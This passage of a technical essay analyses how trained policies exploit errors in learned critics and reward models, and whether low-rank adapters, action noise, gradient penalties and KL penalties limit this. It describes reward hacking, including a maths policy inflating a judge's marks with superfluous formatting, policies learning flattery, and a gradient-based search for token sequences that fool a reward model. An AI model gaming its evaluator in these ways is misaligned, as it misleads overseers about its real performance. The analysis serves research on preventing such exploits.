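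The method also worked on agents that play Pong by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) froze the Q-network and trained a second network to alter each frame slightly so that the agent would aim for the middle fifth of the opponent's side. The agents pursued the new goal, so one fixed set of weights in the second network was enough to steer the Q-network throughout a game. This differs from a policy exploiting its own critic, because the attack changed the state given to the Q-network, whereas a policy changes the action it scores.

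Classifiers this old may have more shared errors than current reward models do. But training with HPSv2 led several generators to produce overly saturated colours, and this looks like the result of a shared error, since saturation can raise the score of almost any picture.

### Low-rank updates and frozen decoders

Engineers often limit what training can change, usually to save memory. DRaFT, for example, uses low-rank updates, which train only the thin matrices B and A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix W, a rank-8 update has 16,000 trainable weights instead of a million.

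That sounds like a severe limit, but an exploit may need very little of it. A layer turns its input x into Wx. If u is the gradient of the evaluator's score with respect to Wx, then the gradient with respect to W is u xᵀ, a matrix of rank one. Even the smallest adapter has room for the attack step in a single state. Over many states, the sum of the terms u xᵀ can have a high rank, so a low-rank update has to leave some of it out. But if a shared error produces the same u in every state, the sum is

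Σ u xᵀ = u (Σ x)ᵀ

which still has rank one. So a rank limit tends to squeeze out exploits that work in only a few states, and leaves room for those that work everywhere. Training also chooses B and A to raise the score, so the directions it keeps are nothing like the ten random ones in the earlier calculation.

DRaFT's generators behave this way. One style spread from animal prompts to other subjects. Clark and colleagues also report that, in a larger run on three combined rewards, the generator sometimes added rich detail even when the prompt asked for a simple style.

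Fewer experiments vary the rank. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) fine-tuned SANA-Sprint, a fast image generator, directly on a reward and scored the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains what its prompt describes. With one generation step, adapters of rank 8, 16, 64 and 128 scored 0.59, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.67. The smallest adapter scored worst, but it should have scored best if low capacity protected the generator. Fine-tuning also lowered the generator's score from 0.72 to 0.66 with two steps and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four. The paper attributes these drops to overfitting on the reward.

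GenEval alone can't show how much of this was exploitation, because a small adapter might simply damage the generator more for the same gain in reward. Separating the two would require comparing ranks at equal reward. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that tuning the optimiser separately for each rank mixes up the effects of rank and tuning. The paper avoids this by keeping the training settings fixed, but that may favour whichever rank the settings suit.

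In language models, a small adapter can reach almost as much reward as a large one. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on school maths problems for 100 steps. As the adapter's rank rose from 8 to 128, the mean reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844. The experiment did not measure exploitation, and the model learned from answers it had sampled rather than through pathwise updates. But what an adapter can represent doesn't depend on the type of update, so the result is a reason to doubt that rank 8 would stop pathwise training from reaching a high score, with or without an exploit.

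A frozen decoder limits the generator in a different way. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, which a decoder expands to 512 × 512 pixels in three colours. DRaFT's gradient passes through the decoder, but training changes only the network before it. The compressed image has about 16,000 numbers and the final one about 786,000, so most small changes to the pixels are impossible. If the directions in which the decoder can change the pixels were random, the part of a pixel gradient lying along them would have about 14% of its length.

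The decoder's limits come from learning to reproduce real pictures, so it can probably produce fur and bright colours much more easily than the fine noise of a classical attack. If so, it blocks some exploits for as long as it stays frozen. It doesn't block every fine-grained exploit, since Kim and Sim found rising sensitivity to small changes in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses the same kind of decoder.

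The main method in *Noise Hypernetworks* is a stricter version of this idea. It freezes the whole generator and trains a network to adjust only the starting noise, so every result is still an image that the original generator could have made. With two generation steps, more trainable weights improved its GenEval score, from 0.70 and 0.71 at ranks 8 and 16 to 0.75 at ranks 64 and 128. At the higher ranks it beat the untrained generator's 0.72, while direct fine-tuning fell below 0.72. This suggests that where the weights act matters more than how many there are, although the two methods may differ in other ways that affect the score.

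### What happens as generators grow

A larger network can usually adjust its output in one state with less effect on the others. In the update formula, the terms that link different states become small compared with the term for the state itself, so the policy comes closer to an attacker who treats every state separately. It can then exploit errors that used to cancel. The gap between 52.0% and 89.1% that Poursaeed and colleagues found gives a rough idea of how much a generator could gain from tailoring its outputs. A large network can also still use the shared exploits, since it can apply one pattern everywhere. Any protection from limited capacity therefore weakens as generators grow, unless the evaluator improves as well.

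Comparisons of real generators are harder to interpret. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in size, yet Jena and colleagues found that the two models needed very different KL penalties. Engineers therefore can't reuse a safe penalty from one size on another, but this difference doesn't show which size exploits its reward more.

Hong and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of capacity when they trained two sizes of Janus-Pro on HPSv2, with both learning from sampled images. Only the larger model's images became less realistic. This doesn't establish that the larger model was better at finding exploits, because its images were much more realistic to begin with, so it had less to gain.

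The robot gained from its first two steps only because it started with the wrong push. A more capable policy might start at (1, 0), which is already the best action. The critic's gradient there is (0, 3), which comes entirely from the critic's error, so following it lowers the true value from the first step. A larger generator can therefore lose more from the same evaluator even if it is no better at finding exploits.

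## Does randomness in the policy hide the evaluator's errors?

A policy that adds noise to its actions receives the critic's average score over a region of actions, so a narrow error in the critic affects its score less. How much the noise helps depends on how wide the error is and whether training can reduce the noise.

### Narrow errors fade and broad ones remain

Suppose the policy aims at an action μ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Its expected score is

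Q̃(μ) = E[Q(μ + σz)]

where z is standard Gaussian noise. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, call this the smoothed action value. It is a blurred copy of the critic, in which each point holds a weighted average of the scores nearby. While σ stays fixed, pathwise and score-function updates both climb Q̃ on average.

Now suppose the critic wrongly adds a bump of height b around some action c:

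b exp(−‖a − c‖² / 2w²)

where w is the bump's width. Blurring makes the bump lower and wider. In d dimensions, its peak falls to a fraction

(w² / (w² + σ²))^(d/2)

of the original height. With w = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the ratio in brackets is 0.01/0.26, or about 0.038. In one dimension, its square root leaves 20% of the peak. In six dimensions, its cube leaves about 0.006%.

Noise does not hide a false slope. If the error is g·a for some fixed vector g, its average over the noise is g·μ, because the noise around μ averages to zero. The policy therefore climbs the slope exactly as it would without noise.

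| Error in the critic | Left after noise of 0.5, one dimension | Left after noise of 0.5, six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Bump of width 0.1 | 20% | 0.006% |
| Bump of width 0.5 | 71% | 13% |
| Bump of width 2 | 97% | 83% |
| Straight slope | 100% | 100% |

The six-dimensional figures assume a bump that is equally narrow in every direction. An error that is 0.1 wide in one direction and constant in the other five keeps 20% of its height.

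If adversarial examples come mostly from slopes in the model's output, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, noise in the policy does not hide these classical errors. It also does not hide errors like a preference for saturated colours, which probably extend over a wide range of images.

Adding fixed noise to the policy's actions can work well against a narrow error in the critic. Suppose an action's true value is minus its squared distance from the best action, and the critic adds a bump of height 3 and width 0.1 at a distance of 1. The critic then scores the top of the bump at 3 − 1 = 2 and the best action at 0, so a deterministic policy scores highest on the bump, where the true value is −1. With noise of width 0.5 in one dimension, the critic's score averaged over the noise peaks only about 0.3 from the best action, where the true value is −0.1. The noise replaces the exploit with a small,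 permanent bias, and in six dimensions even that bias is negligible.

In this example, however, the noise lowers the average true value by 0.25 per dimension, or 1.5 in six dimensions, which is more than the exploit would have lowered it. Engineers can avoid that loss by switching the noise off after training, but during training the noise still hides narrow peaks of real value as well as false ones. A robot may never learn to fit a key into a lock if its hand shakes too much while it trains.

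Blurring also lets an error affect the policy from farther away. Half a unit from the one-dimensional bump, its slope is about 0.0006 for a deterministic policy and 0.7 for the noisy one. Noise can therefore draw a policy towards an error it would otherwise never have encountered.

### Why learned noise tends to shrink

Training often adjusts σ as well as μ. Nachum and colleagues proved that the derivative of the smoothed value with respect to the noise's variance is half its second derivative with respect to the action. The second derivative is negative at a peak, so training raises the score by reducing the noise. In a dip it is positive, so training increases the noise. On a straight slope it is zero, so the noise doesn't change.

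They tested this on a one-dimensional reward with two peaks, starting the policy on the lower one. Both methods differentiated a learned critic. DDPG, a standard method for training deterministic policies, never left the lower peak. Its exploration had reached the higher peak, but its update used only the slope at the current action. The other method, which used a policy with learned noise, crossed to the higher peak. The noise shrank at first, grew on the way across, and fell to nearly zero on arrival.

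Both peaks in this test were real reward. If the higher one had been an error in the critic, the same process would have moved the policy to it and then reduced the noise until almost every action landed at the top. Learned noise can therefore delay a narrow exploit at best, because the policy still scores highest when it always picks the action at the top of the tallest peak. The randomness of a language model offers no more protection by itself, since training can move nearly all the probability to one reply.

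Engineers often counter this with a bonus for randomness. In soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced, the policy maximises the expected sum over time of

r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s))

where r is the reward and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its actions. The weight α (no longer the step size) sets how much the spread counts. SAC updates the policy with pathwise gradients through a learned critic.

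How much noise survives depends on the shape of the critic. Near a peak whose curvature is h in every dimension, noise lowers the expected score by hσ²/2 per dimension, and the bonus adds α ln σ plus a constant. The total, α ln σ − hσ²/2, is highest where α/σ = hσ, which gives

σ² = α / h

When α = 0, the best variance is zero, which is consistent with Haarnoja and colleagues' point that the objective reduces to the ordinary one as α approaches zero.

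Under this formula, the policy's noise is smallest where the critic's peak is sharpest. With α = 0.2, the noise settles at about 0.32 around the best action in the bump example, where h = 2. On top of the bump, where h is about 300, it settles at 0.026, roughly a quarter of the bump's width. A policy trained with an entropy bonus can therefore still concentrate its actions on the bump.

It does collect a smaller bonus there. Putting σ² = α/h back into the objective shows that a peak with curvature h₁ beats one with curvature h₂ only if its score is higher by more than

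(αd/2) ln(h₁/h₂)

The bump scores 2 more than the best action and is about 150 times as sharply curved. The objective favours the best action only if α is above roughly 0.8 in one dimension, or 0.13 in six. A large enough bonus therefore blocks this exploit for a policy with a single Gaussian peak. A more flexible policy would divide its actions between the two peaks, because the ideal policy has probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) shows. The bonus then limits the exploit's share of the actions but doesn't eliminate it at any α.

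For the robot with the false slope 3a₂, exp(Q/α) is a Gaussian centred on (1, 1.5), the same wrong action as before. The bonus adds noise around that action, but the wrist is still twisted on average.

α is hard to choose because the right value depends on the scale of the reward. The later version of SAC adjusts α during training so that the average entropy over the visited states matches a target. This keeps the noise from vanishing overall, but the policy can still be almost deterministic in a few states where the critic has sharp peaks.

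Both SAC papers repeat an earlier claim that maximum-entropy policies are robust to errors in models and estimates. The calculation supports this for narrow errors only. SAC outperforms DDPG, but this isn't enough to confirm the claim, because a noisy policy also explores more widely and so gives its critic more varied data.

### Noise in the critic's training targets

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, were concerned that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic. Their algorithm, TD3, keeps the policy deterministic while it learns and instead adds noise to the actions that the critic learns from.

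A critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its target for an action is the reward that followed plus its estimate for the next state, s′:

y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′) + ε)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. (TD3 uses slowly updated copies of the critic and policy here.) The noise ε is new. It has a standard deviation of 0.2, and Fujimoto and colleagues clip it at ±0.5. Without it, a false spike at the next action would enter the target at full height, raise the critic's estimate for the earlier action, and spread from there to still earlier ones. With it, a bump of width 0.1 enters at about 45% of its height in one dimension and at less than 1% in six.

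The policy's own update has no such noise. It follows the gradient at the exact action μ(s), so it can still climb a spike in the critic's estimate for the current state. Target noise mainly limits how far an error spreads to other states.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured how much each part of TD3 contributes by training simulated robots for a million time steps, ten times per setting. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training.

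| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Tuned baseline | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Baseline plus target noise | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

Removing target noise from TD3 reduced reward by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d, 6% on HalfCheetah and almost nothing on Ant. Adding it to the baseline raised reward on three robots but lowered it on Hopper, where removing it had done the most damage. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, removing TD3's paired critics lowered reward more than removing the noise did. Target noise is therefore useful, but it doesn't protect a policy by itself. The experiment measured reward, not the critic's errors, so it can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding exploits.

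A policy doesn't need randomness to perform well either. TD3 outperformed SAC in these tests, although Haarnoja and colleagues later reported the reverse with an improved SAC.

### Certified smoothing and attacks that average

Noise has a mixed record as a defence against adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it a mathematical guarantee. Their method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p, with p above one half, no change to the image shorter than

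σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The guarantee holds against every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Other random defences did much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked by making the classifier's gradients unhelpful, without removing the adversarial examples. Some of the seven relied on chance, for instance by randomly resizing the image or switching off parts of the network. A single gradient is then misleading, but an attacker can average the gradients from many random versions and follow the average. This and related techniques defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

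A policy that trains with its own noise resembles the attacker who averages over random draws. Each pathwise update uses the critic's gradient at randomly shifted actions, and the average of these gradients over many draws is the gradient of Q̃. Training therefore searches for actions that score highly despite the noise.

The guarantee doesn't transfer, because it covers only short moves from a given starting point. Noise limits how steep a bounded score can be. If the critic's scores lie between 0 and 1, the slope of Q̃ cannot exceed 1/(σ√(2π)), which is about 0.8 for σ = 0.5. An attacker who may move an input by only 0.1 can then gain at most 0.08. But the same limit would allow a policy that moves by 1.25 or more to gain the full range. Unless something else restricts how far the policy moves, the noise only increases the distance it must move to reach a broad exploit.

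### Penalising steepness in place of adding noise

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid sharp errors by a different route. They argue that reward hacking often means settling on a sharp peak of the reward model, and they train the policy to maximise

J(θ) − λ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected score, the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to work out which way the penalty pushes.

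Their theory links flatness to accuracy. The penalty favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the expected score. For a policy with fixed Gaussian noise and a smooth reward model, a flat peak in the weights is also flat in the actions, since changing the weights moves the average action. Two similar actions from a policy at such a peak will therefore rarely receive very different scores.

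The last step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. If two actions lie within δ of each other, their true rewards differ by at most Lδ. A pair whose scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ, must then contain an error. Let P be the probability of drawing such a pair from the policy, and let ℓ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the function that converts a difference in reward into the probability that a judge prefers the better output. The reward model's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

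2(ℓ(K) − ℓ(Lδ))² P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013.

This inequality shows that sharpness implies error, but it doesn't follow that a flat critic is accurate. When there are no sharp pairs, the inequality only bounds the excess below by zero. For example, the robot's critic has a false optimum at (1, 1.5) with exactly the same curvature as the true one at (1, 0). Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat but incorrect peaks, and could even cause reward hacking if the reward model has them, though they did not observe this in their experiments. The conference listing gives their paper's title as *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but "mitigates" would be more accurate than "prevents".

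The penalty also leaves every smooth peak of J at its original height, because the gradient there is zero, so it doesn't block an exploit in the strict sense. But it can change which peak training reaches, and it makes sharp peaks harder to stay on. Near a peak of curvature h, the penalised objective has curvature h + 2λh², so fixed-size steps overshoot a sharp peak more easily.

All the experiments used language models and score-function gradients. For each prompt, the policy generated several replies, and the update raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

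To test the theory, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and a learned reward model to supply the score. One run used reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in a KL penalty with the current policy. After the reward levelled off in that run, the gradient's size, the sharpness of the policy and the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs fell together. In a separate experiment, a strong gradient penalty brought the reward model's loss below its starting value, while neither a KL penalty nor resets did. This is good evidence that the gradient penalty can lead a policy to outputs that the reward model scores more accurately.

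The main comparison used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later judged the policy's replies against reference replies. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training.

| Win rate | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
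| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty won at every size, but its lead was wide only for the largest model. For the middle size, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process, including the reward model, three times. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time and beat resets twice. In the remaining run, which had the most accurate reward model, resets reached 42.4% and the gradient penalty 40.2%. Averaged over the three runs, win rates were 32.6% for the gradient penalty, 30.6% for resets and 30.4% for the KL penalty. Each method's win rate varied by at least 11 percentage points between runs, so the choice of method mattered less than the starting model and its reward model.

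The clearest case of exploitation came from school maths problems. A small language model, given the correct answer, judged the policy's solutions on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's marks rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the policy began to add superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. A policy with 1.5 billion weights started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9% without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty for this task, so a better KL setting might have narrowed the gap.

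The gradient penalty also helped when a fixed rule checked the answers. On harder maths problems, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.6% with the penalty and to 54.8% without it. The unpenalised policy kept improving on the easiest questions while getting worse on difficult ones. The paper calls this a form of reward hacking, but the policy isn't exploiting an evaluator's error, because a correct answer to an easy question deserves the reward the rule gives it.

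The theory doesn't seem to fully explain the gains. It requires computing the penalty on new replies from the slightly shifted policy, but the standard implementation reuses the old ones to save time. In a test with one run per setting, reusing old replies reached a win rate of 58.4% at the best penalty strength, while sampling new ones reached 53.0%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra randomness of new samples.

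The theory applies to pathwise training more readily than the win rates do. It assumes continuous actions and Gaussian noise, which describes a robot's policy better than a language model, and the penalty doesn't require score-function gradients. The size of the benefit may well differ, because in practice the method penalises the gradient of a single batch, which contains sampling noise as well as the true slope. With score-function updates, this noise tends to be larger when replies to the same prompt receive very different scores, so some of the benefit may come from discouraging such differences. Pathwise gradients usually contain less sampling noise, so the penalty would have less noise to reduce. The nearest pathwise evidence is that Kim and Sim's flattened reward succeeded with image generators.

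## Does a penalty for leaving the reference model rule exploits out?

Training with a KL penalty maximises

E[S(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where S(x) is the evaluator's score for output x, π is the policy's distribution of outputs, and π₀ is the reference model's. The weight β sets how much score each nat of divergence costs. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the policy's own outputs. It is infinite if the policy produces anything to which the reference model gives no probability. It is also infinite for a deterministic policy over continuous actions when the reference model is random, so the penalty needs a policy with some randomness.

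### What the penalised objective favours

The best policy under this objective is the reference model, reweighted by score:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(S(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective. For any policy π,

E[S(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. The objective therefore peaks at π* for both pathwise and score-function training, although a policy of limited capacity may be unable to reach that peak.

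Suppose an exploit has probability v under the reference model, and the evaluator scores it Δ higher than everything else, with all other outputs scoring the same. Its probability under the best policy is

v exp(Δ/β) / (1 − v + v exp(Δ/β))

When v is small, this exceeds one half once the surplus Δ is greater than about β ln(1/v). For an exploit with a probability of one in a million and β = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.38.

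| Surplus score | Exploit's share of outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.38 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

The penalty caps this exploit's probability but doesn't block the exploit, because any surplus raises that probability above v. When the surplus is well below the threshold, the cap is low enough that the exploit hardly matters, but well above the threshold the cap is useless. The threshold is proportional to β but grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. Halving β to 0.05 halves the threshold to 0.69, and the exploit would have to be a million times rarer to bring it back to 1.38.

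A broad error has no such threshold. Take a single action whose reference distribution is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and suppose the evaluator's score is a false slope, g·a. Multiplying the Gaussian by exp(ga/β) gives another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of

μ₀ + σ₀² g/β

Without the penalty, the policy would follow the slope indefinitely. The penalty limits the shift in the mean to a fixed amount. For g = 3 and σ₀ = 0.5, the shift is 0.75 when β = 1 and 7.5 when β = 0.1. The same formula applies when the slope reflects a real preference, so the penalty suppresses a false preference and an equally steep real one by the same amount.

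The robot example already included this cap. For a policy with fixed noise of 0.5 in each number and β = 0.5, the KL penalty is exactly a₁² + a₂², which is the distance penalty that stopped training at (0.5, 0.75).

### When rare outputs have extreme scores

Because the threshold grows so slowly with rarity, a very rare output can still dominate the trained policy's outputs if its score is high enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when the penalty fails completely for this reason. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the evaluator's error, and ask how quickly large values become rare under the reference model.

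A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. A distribution where this chance falls like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as small as you like.

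Their proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high score t, raising the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, and scaling down the rest evenly. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero, while the average score rises by at least c in the limit. Raising the probability slightly more, to t^(−0.8), makes the average grow without limit. The table shows the results for scores that start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³.

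| Score t | New chance of exceeding t | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 |

If the chance of exceeding x fell like e^(−x) instead, the same change at t = 100 would raise the average by 2.5 and move the policy 2.4 nats from the reference model. At t = 10,000, it would raise the average by 6.3 and move the policy 6.3 nats. With light tails, a higher average therefore requires moving further from the reference model.

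In the last row of the table, the policy behaves like the reference model more than 99.99% of the time, so it is hardly more useful than that model. Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed, the average score can go to infinity as the KL divergence goes to zero, while average utility ends no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In this case Z is infinite for every β, so the reweighting formula fails and the objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

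These results apply to language models as well as to single actions. The proof assumes that each chosen token (a word or part of a word) extends the text in a predictable way, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold for ordinary training on a reward model.

Kwa and colleagues prove a much more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's average utility grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The reweighting formula shows why independence matters. The factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and if X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of utility. As long as both factors have finite averages, training on the flawed score therefore produces the same distribution of utility as training on a perfect one.

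Real evaluators probably don't meet this condition, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. An exploit is precisely an output where a large error goes with a low true worth. They also show that milder conditions can fail. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution. For outputs with utility between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, and for all others the error is zero. The evaluator is then unbiased at every level of utility, and its errors have light tails. But the highest scores nearly all come from mediocre outputs with lucky errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never brings average utility above about 1, whereas with independent errors of sufficiently light tail it would rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average as 0, but the normal tails put it at 1.)

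The split between heavy and light tails also appears without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that picks at random among reference outputs scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, including independence, as the threshold rises, average utility returns to the reference level if the errors are heavy-tailed and grows without limit if they are light-tailed.

The proof shows that bad policies with high scores and tiny divergences exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both keep growing, in which case utility could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once scores are very high, making a policy's rare exploits more extreme raises its score more than improving its ordinary outputs does.

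Limiting the score rules out the catastrophe. If all scores lie within a range of width R, then by Pinsker's inequality a divergence of D nats can raise the average score by at most R√(D/2). For a range of 10 and a divergence of 0.0005 nats, that is about 0.16, compared with the rise of 24 in the table. But a limit may also hide real differences. A trading system scored on clipped profits, for example, has no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one if both are past the limit.

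### Searching for a sequence that breaks the penalty

Kwa and colleagues then tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

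Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also attacked Starling directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a language model's safety training. It is an adversarial attack adapted to text, and it uses gradients to find candidate token swaps. They ran it for 1,000 rounds to search for high-scoring sequences of 133 tokens.

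The best sequence scored 2.24. Llama's average was about −0.33, judging by the reported gain, so the surplus was about 2.57. The natural logarithm of the sequence's probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 in average score. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own texts, which would gain far more.

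The threshold β ln(1/v) also implies that the cap effectively blocks this exploit. The sequence would take over only if its surplus exceeded 1,340β. At β = 0.1 that is 134, about fifty times the actual surplus of 2.57, which would be enough only if β fell below 0.002. Other nonsense sequences might score equally well, but even 10^100 of them, all as likely as the first, would lower the threshold at β = 0.1 only from 134 to 111.

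This is good evidence that a KL penalty stops classical adversarial exploits, in which the attacker assembles a strange input that nobody would write. It is much weaker evidence about exploits in general, because the search looked for high scores regardless of how likely the text was, while penalised training looks for high-scoring text that the reference model could easily have produced. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and that the independence needed for the reassuring theorem seems to fail in practice. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training on reward models has worked as well as it has.

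### Exploits that the reference model finds likely

Even an ordinary text of 133 tokens is improbable as an exact sequence. If the average token has a probability of e⁻¹, its log-probability is −133. But a policy can exploit a feature that many texts share instead of repeating one exact text, and then v in the threshold is the combined probability of all the texts with that feature.

Suppose one in ten of the reference model's replies flatters the user, and the reward model overrates flattery by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.22, and the best policy flatters in 94% of its replies. Engineers would have to raise β to about 0.45 to hold that share to 25%, which would also weaken everything useful the policy learns from the reward. The over-saturated colours of image generators probably belong to this group, because a generator can produce vivid pictures before this training starts.

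A reference model may also give substantial probability to bad behaviour in situations it has never seen. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues this for a reference model trained to predict what trusted people do. In a new situation, those people's past behaviour doesn't establish that they would carry on as before, so a careful predictor gives some probability to other simple patterns of behaviour, including ones the people would never choose. The KL divergence from following such a pattern then depends on how simple the pattern is, not on how harmful it is.

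A predictor of this kind might assign a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, to a pattern that takes 20 bits to describe. Switching to that pattern adds about 14 nats of divergence from the reference model once, but the extra reward can continue as long as the agent keeps acting. At β = 0.1, the penalty for switching is about 1.39, which a surplus of 0.01 per step offsets after 139 steps. Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an idealised predictor and describe current systems as too weak to show the failure in exactly this form. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust the penalty for capable agents on long tasks, but it is less relevant to a generator that makes one picture at a time.

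### Does a weak penalty amplify small errors?

For critics, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove a lemma about how errors pass into the policy. Let Q be the true critic and Q̃ a learned one that is never wrong by more than ε for any action in a given state. Reweight the same reference policy by each of them, as in the formula for π*. The two resulting policies then satisfy

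KL ≤ 2ε/β

TV ≤ ½(exp(2ε/β) − 1)

where TV, the total variation, is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. The second limit grows exponentially with 1/β, and Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak penalty can amplify small critic errors exponentially.

The lemma supports less than that. Both inequalities are upper limits, so neither shows that a large change occurs. The second limit passes 1 once 2ε/β exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1, and is then uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. Combining the first limit with Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation of at most √(ε/β), which doesn't grow exponentially.

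The relative weight of two actions can grow exponentially. If the critic overrates one action by ε and underrates another by ε, reweighting multiplies the odds of the first over the second by an unwarranted factor of exp(2ε/β). With ε = 0.1, this factor is 7.4 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.01. This is the exploit threshold again, with a surplus of 2ε.

A large change in the policy also need not do much harm. The best policy under the learned critic has an average learned score at least as high as the reference policy's, since otherwise keeping the reference policy would have been better. Each average differs from the true one by at most ε, so the new policy's true value in that state can't fall more than 2ε below the reference policy's, however small β is.

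Serious damage requires a large critic error on at least one action. But ε has to cover every possible action, including those for which the critic has no data, and a critic that learns partly from its own predictions can build up large errors there. Dong and colleagues are right to want a policy that avoids such actions, but because of these errors rather than the lemma's exponential.

### How current methods set the penalty

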